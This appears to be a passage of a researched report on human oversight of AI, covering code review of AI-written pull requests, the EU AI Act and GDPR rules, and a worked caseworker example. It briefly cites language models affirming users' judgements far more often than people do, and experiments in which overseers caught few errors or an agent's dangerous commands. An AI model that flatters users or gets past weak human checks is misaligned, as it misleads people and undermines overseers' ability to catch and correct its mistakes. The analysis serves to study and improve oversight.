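Other companies and projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in the repositories of 224 organisations, people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per line of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with traceable AI use and 46% for the rest. Some of the second group may contain unidentified AI-written code.

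*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review. AI agents dominated the reviews that took place, and the people involved were often directing an agent rather than judging the code themselves. A count of pull requests with human activity would therefore overstate how many of them a person had evaluated.

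AI reviewers don't remove the problem of volume, because developers have to review the AI's comments too, according to the survey and interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). While 89% of developers check whether those comments are valid, only 13% use AI to decide which pull requests deserve their attention. This could be one of AI's most valuable uses when people can't review everything.

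### What a reversion rate can miss

The share of changes that were reversed at He and colleagues' company stayed stable, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Automated reviewers and tests may have caught many of the errors that people would have found. But somebody reverses a change only after noticing a problem, tracing it to that change and deciding to undo it. If the share of faulty changes doubled while the proportion of faults that people noticed halved, the share of reversals would stay the same.

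Developers can also repair a fault without reversing the change that caused it. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. They can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature, which is somewhat reassuring. However, this check doesn't show whether the fix concerned the same code, and it misses repairs by colleagues.

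Some faults take longer to appear. A security hole may do no harm until an attacker finds it, and code that is hard to maintain may not cause trouble for years. Reversals per developer also rose about 1.4-fold, so the company had more faulty changes to undo even though they made up a smaller share of its output.

The software company is only a partial test of Naito's argument, because it employs its developers and can run tests on their code. Naito's argument covers fields where outsiders can submit as much as they like and no mechanical check can establish whether a submission is right. Naito proposes that patent offices and courts limit how much they accept for review at once, using countable features such as the number of pages or claims to estimate the work involved. A company or hospital that generates its own output can produce less of it. The New York health system, for example, could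 stop drafting replies to messages that nobody intends to answer.

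## What does the law ask of human overseers, and does it work?

European Union law requires human oversight of some AI systems and restricts fully automated decisions about people, such as a public office's decision about who gets sickness benefit. The main oversight rules, in the AI Act, don't apply yet, so nobody has measured their effect. But they rely on overseers having certain abilities, and researchers have tested several of these.

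### What the AI Act requires

The Act divides the work of oversight between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, such as a stop button, or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. Both kinds of measure must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

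Article 14 specifies how many reviewers are needed for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If each would accept 60% of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, 36% would get past both. More would get through if both people found the same faces confusing. EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate.

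The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think the system poses a risk to people's health, safety or rights, they must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. But they remain free to organise their own resources, and the article sets no limit on how many cases one overseer may handle.

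The 2026 amendments kept the duty to assign competent overseers unchanged, as the current text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows, but they weakened a broader training duty. The Act originally required every provider and deployer to ensure that its staff knew enough about AI. Under the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they need only take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

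### Which uses of language models count?

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, not on whether it contains a language model. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) say that a system can be high-risk because it is, or is part of, a regulated product, such as some medical devices, or because it serves a listed purpose. The list includes decisions on public benefits, creditworthiness and the price of health insurance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. A chatbot that answers employees' general questions is therefore not high-risk, but the same model can become part of a high-risk system if an office uses it to assess claims for public benefits.

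A system with a listed purpose can still be exempt if it performs only a minor task, such as preparing material for a decision. A provider can't get this exemption simply by requiring human involvement, according to the passage of the draft guidelines quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). Examples from the European Commission show where the line falls for a benefits office:

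| What the system does for a caseworker | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit | Yes |
| Flags claims that a person should investigate for fraud | Yes |
| Answers legal questions about a particular claim | Yes |
| Answers factual questions, such as the claimant's age | Exempt, if the caseworker reviews the information |
| Summarises medical reports | Exempt, if the caseworker reviews the relevant information in the reports |

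The last exemption is hard to defend. A summary that leaves out a relapse can decide a claim as surely as a recommendation can, and omissions are among the hardest errors to notice. The exemption makes sense only if the caseworker still reads the reports, in which case the summary saves little time. If she doesn't read them, Article 14 still doesn't apply to the tool, even if the summary misleads her. The guidelines are only a draft, and even the final version won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

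### When the duties begin

The rules for listed purposes were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments postponing them entered into force on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The EU's lawmakers blamed the postponement on late technical standards and delays in setting up the national bodies that will supervise and assess these systems.

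Systems already in use before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that installs a system in 2027 could run it for almost three years without complying with Article 14. Providers often replace the language model inside a product, so how long the exemption lasts may depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change in design.

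### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), another European rule, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply when a contract requires such a decision, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. In the third, which is the likely one for a benefits office, the authorising law must provide suitable safeguards.

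The rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so an office might try to avoid it by having someone sign whatever the software produces. European data protection authorities rejected this in 2018 guidance, which says that the person's involvement must be more than a token gesture and that they must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. That case concerned a score from a separate company, but its reasoning might extend to a draft that caseworkers almost always follow.

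The European Commission wants to loosen Article 22. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, says the proposal would replace the general ban with rules that make automated decisions easier. According to *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by the digital rights group EDRi, an early compromise between member states dropped this change. The member states agreed their position in October 2026 but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Until the two sides agree on a change, the current Article 22 applies.

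Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more automated decisions than the GDPR but keeps the right to human intervention, and treats a decision as fully automated if no person was meaningfully involved. A California law in force since January 2025 prohibits health insurers from letting AI refuse care as medically unnecessary. A physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision, even if a language model drafts the refusal.

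Requiring a qualified person to approve a decision doesn't ensure that they look at the case. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed off on more than 300,000 refusals in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. The software it used matched diagnoses to procedures and was not a language model, but doctors could approve refusals drafted by a language model just as quickly.

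### Can overseers do what the Act assumes?

Article 14 lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do. Experiments have tested something close to each:

| What the overseer must be able to do | What people did in experiments |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and detect anomalies | Six of 48 participants mentioned unprompted that an AI had become less reliable, though it ended up wrong every time (Schlicker and colleagues) |
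| Stay aware of automation bias | Physicians with 20 hours of AI training still scored 14 points lower when some of the advice was wrong (Qazi and colleagues) |
| Interpret the output correctly | Radiologists followed most wrong advice when GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses (Spitzer and colleagues) |
| Disregard or override the output | Doctors made the AI's results worse in four of seven studies (Campagner and colleagues) |
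| Intervene or stop the system | Paid testers refused 13.6% of an agent's dangerous commands (Anthropic) |

None of these experiments used a system built to comply with Article 14, and better design might help. But the Act requires providers to make these abilities possible without specifying how well anyone must exercise them. A provider might argue that a warning about automation bias is enough to keep overseers aware of it, but the physicians' results suggest that knowing about the bias doesn't stop people from following bad advice. Mitchell and colleagues likewise object that rules for AI list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether they can realistically do it at each decision.

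McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody explains how to provide a competent overseer or enforce the requirement. The law does provide for fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for companies that break these rules, and each member state decides how far fines apply to public bodies. But an authority will struggle to prove that oversight is ineffective if nobody has said what effective oversight achieves. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes companies that offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight, which may show who is responsible but not whether they catch errors.

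The Commission has to publish guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26, and technical standards are still in preparation. Either could call for measured results, such as the share of planted errors that overseers catch.

### Can an oversight rule do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that staff be free to depart from the algorithm's advice, and some called for meaningful human input. Green concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require.

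If that is right, a rule requiring oversight may do more harm than good. Suppose a government agency wants to use an algorithm that critics consider inaccurate or unfair. The agency replies that a person will make the final decision, which reassures enough of the critics for the plan to go ahead. If that person then misses most of the errors, the rule has helped a bad system win approval without making it safe, and the agency has less reason to fix it. Green calls this legitimising flawed algorithms.

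How much harm this does depends on what would happen without the rule. If the agency would otherwise have dropped or fixed the algorithm, the rule has made things worse. If it would have used the same algorithm without human review, even weak review may have reduced errors slightly, unless reviewers introduced more than they caught. Green's argument is strongest for systems so controversial that they would not be approved without a promise of human oversight.

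The AI Act partly avoids the problem, because high-risk systems must also meet requirements on data quality, accuracy and risk management, which a provider can't satisfy by adding a reviewer. The exemption for medical summaries is more vulnerable to Green's criticism, because it relies on a caseworker's review to free the system from those requirements too.

Green proposes that before an agency relies on human oversight, it should have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show with empirical evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

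The AI Act contains a weaker version of the first step. Public bodies must assess the effects of many high-risk systems on people's rights before first use. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* notes that this assessment must cover human oversight measures, though describing a measure is much easier than showing that it works. Utah's staged review of AI prescriptions comes closer to Green's idea because physicians check the earliest cases most closely.

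Requiring evidence could also protect a bad status quo. Caseworkers make mistakes without AI, and an office might keep a slow and inaccurate process because nobody requires evidence that it works. A fair test would compare the new arrangement with unaided caseworkers as well as with the model alone. The office would have to repeat the test when the provider changes the model.

### Who takes the blame?

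Ineffective oversight can also harm the overseer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

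One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in which a valve stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only whether the system had sent the command to close the valve. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, and much of the blame fell on them rather than on the people who designed the panel.

Operators can also share real responsibility. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about the inattention that comes from watching an automated system. She could have braked, but Uber had created a job in which people predictably stop paying attention.

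Article 26 could prevent some of this unfairness if courts read it strictly, because an employer that must provide authority and support can't easily blame an overseer who had neither. A weak reading would add to the unfairness, because the employer could present a training certificate and a job description as proof that any mistake was the overseer's own.

### What mandates can achieve anyway

Another reason to require a human, besides catching errors, is that a person who loses a benefit may need to explain something that isn't in the file to someone with the power to act on it. Unlike someone who signs every draft, a reviewer who hears appeals sees only decisions that somebody thinks are wrong, and often gets new information from the claimant. But appeals miss people who are too ill or too poorly informed to object, and nobody appeals against a benefit granted by mistake.

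Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government removes people from the process. With little human checking, the scheme averaged welfare recipients' yearly income across fortnights, compared the average with what they had reported for each fortnight, and demanded repayment when the two didn't match. Someone who had worked for only part of the year could receive a bill for money they didn't owe. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023 as neither fair nor legal.

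Caseworkers who looked at each file could have spotted many of these false debts, but cancelling debts one at a time couldn't have fixed the scheme, because the income averaging itself was unlawful. Fixing it required someone with the power to stop the whole system, which is a separate reason for a mandate. The AI Act makes the deployer responsible for suspending a risky system, and a sensible office would let caseworkers trigger the suspension.

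Requiring human oversight also makes it harder to say that the computer decided. A named official has to defend the decision and can be required to correct it. This matters even if the official's review doesn't improve accuracy, but holding the official responsible is fair only if they had a real chance to decide otherwise. For a large system, it may be better to hold responsible the person who bought it and set the workload, rather than the caseworker.

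Finally, mandates may encourage providers to build systems that are easier to check. If offices had to demonstrate effective oversight, a tool that showed the relevant passage of a medical report beside each claim would have an advantage over one that produced only a polished decision. The fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study did better with that kind of evidence. But providers have little reason to build such tools if a warning and a stop button satisfy the law.

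### A caseworker who signs the model's drafts

Suppose an office in the EU uses a language model to assess claims for sickness benefit. The model reads the application, medical reports and income records and drafts a decision. A caseworker reads the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it. The system is high-risk because it evaluates whether someone is entitled to a benefit, even though a caseworker signs the decision.

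If reading a file takes 20 minutes, the caseworker can properly check about 22 files in a working day of seven and a half hours. If she signs 60, she becomes answerable for at least 38 decisions she can't have checked properly. The first evidence to ask for is therefore how long she spends on each file and whether she opens the medical reports before signing. If she spends 30 seconds per file, she can't be checking properly, though she could also spend enough time and still check badly.

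The share of drafts that she changes is less informative than it looks. Imagine that 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong. One caseworker fixes 40% of the wrong ones and mistakenly changes 3% of the correct ones. A colleague, wanting to look diligent, changes the same number at random:

| | Wrong drafts changed | Correct drafts changed | Share of all drafts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker who checks the files | 20 | about 28 | 4.9% |
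| Colleague who picks at random | about 2 | about 46 | 4.9% |

A manager who monitors only the last column can't tell them apart. A target for changes would make this worse by rewarding the colleague.

The office could learn much more from an experiment with old files on which a panel of experts has agreed the right decision. It would give caseworkers some files with a correct draft, some with a wrong draft and some with no draft, without saying which drafts were wrong. Suppose they decide correctly in 95% of cases with a correct draft, 45% with a wrong one and 80% with none. If the model is right with probability *p*, then:

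accuracy with the caseworker = *p* × 95% + (1 − *p*) × 45%

With a model that is right 80% of the time, this gives 85%, five points more than the model alone. With a model that is right 90% of the time, it gives 90%, so the caseworker's check adds nothing to accuracy. The office would still be more accurate than it was before it had the model, when caseworkers were right 80% of the time. It could honestly defend the signature as a form of accountability, but it couldn't tell claimants that the signature protects them from the model's mistakes.

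The experiment should also count wrongful refusals separately from wrongful grants, since a wrongful refusal that the caseworker misses can leave a sick person without money for rent. The caseworkers have to do the work themselves. McClune mentions a report that OpenAI contractors hired to grade the model's answers lost their jobs for using AI to do it. A caseworker under pressure might also use AI, and nobody could tell from the signature.

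Test results can't show whether a caseworker feels free to disagree. If she can accept a draft with one click but needs a written justification and a supervisor's approval to reject it, she has a reason to accept drafts she doubts. The office could make both options equally easy, or ask for a short reason in both cases. It should also check whether caseworkers who reject many drafts get worse appraisals for being slow.

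### Oversight as a group effort

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that oversight depends less on one person's relationship with a machine than on relationships between people, including colleagues, developers and those affected by the decisions. Drawing on sociological research, she argues that professional expertise comes from these interactions. Even a capable caseworker sees only her own files, and she learns what counts as a convincing medical report partly by discussing difficult cases with others.

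Banks worries that AI could displace these conversations. A confidently worded draft gives the caseworker less reason to ask a colleague, and a chatbot is more likely to agree with her than a colleague would be. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did. Over time, the caseworker might lose the habit of asking for criticism and the knowledge she needs to judge the drafts.

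The essay does not test experimentally whether stronger relationships catch more errors, but they might. Suppose the model misreads one hospital's report form, and each of 20 caseworkers sees the mistake once a month. Each fixes what looks like an isolated error, although the office sees 20 of them a month. If the caseworkers compare notes, they can recognise a fault in the system, and a developer can fix it for everyone. Claimants can also help, because they may know that a report is missing or that the model has confused two conditions.

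An inspector could therefore ask the office what happened after the last ten corrections. If caseworkers fixed the drafts and the model kept making the same mistake, the office was checking individual decisions without overseeing the system. The inspector could also ask when a caseworker last had the system suspended, and whether anyone at the office knows how to do it.
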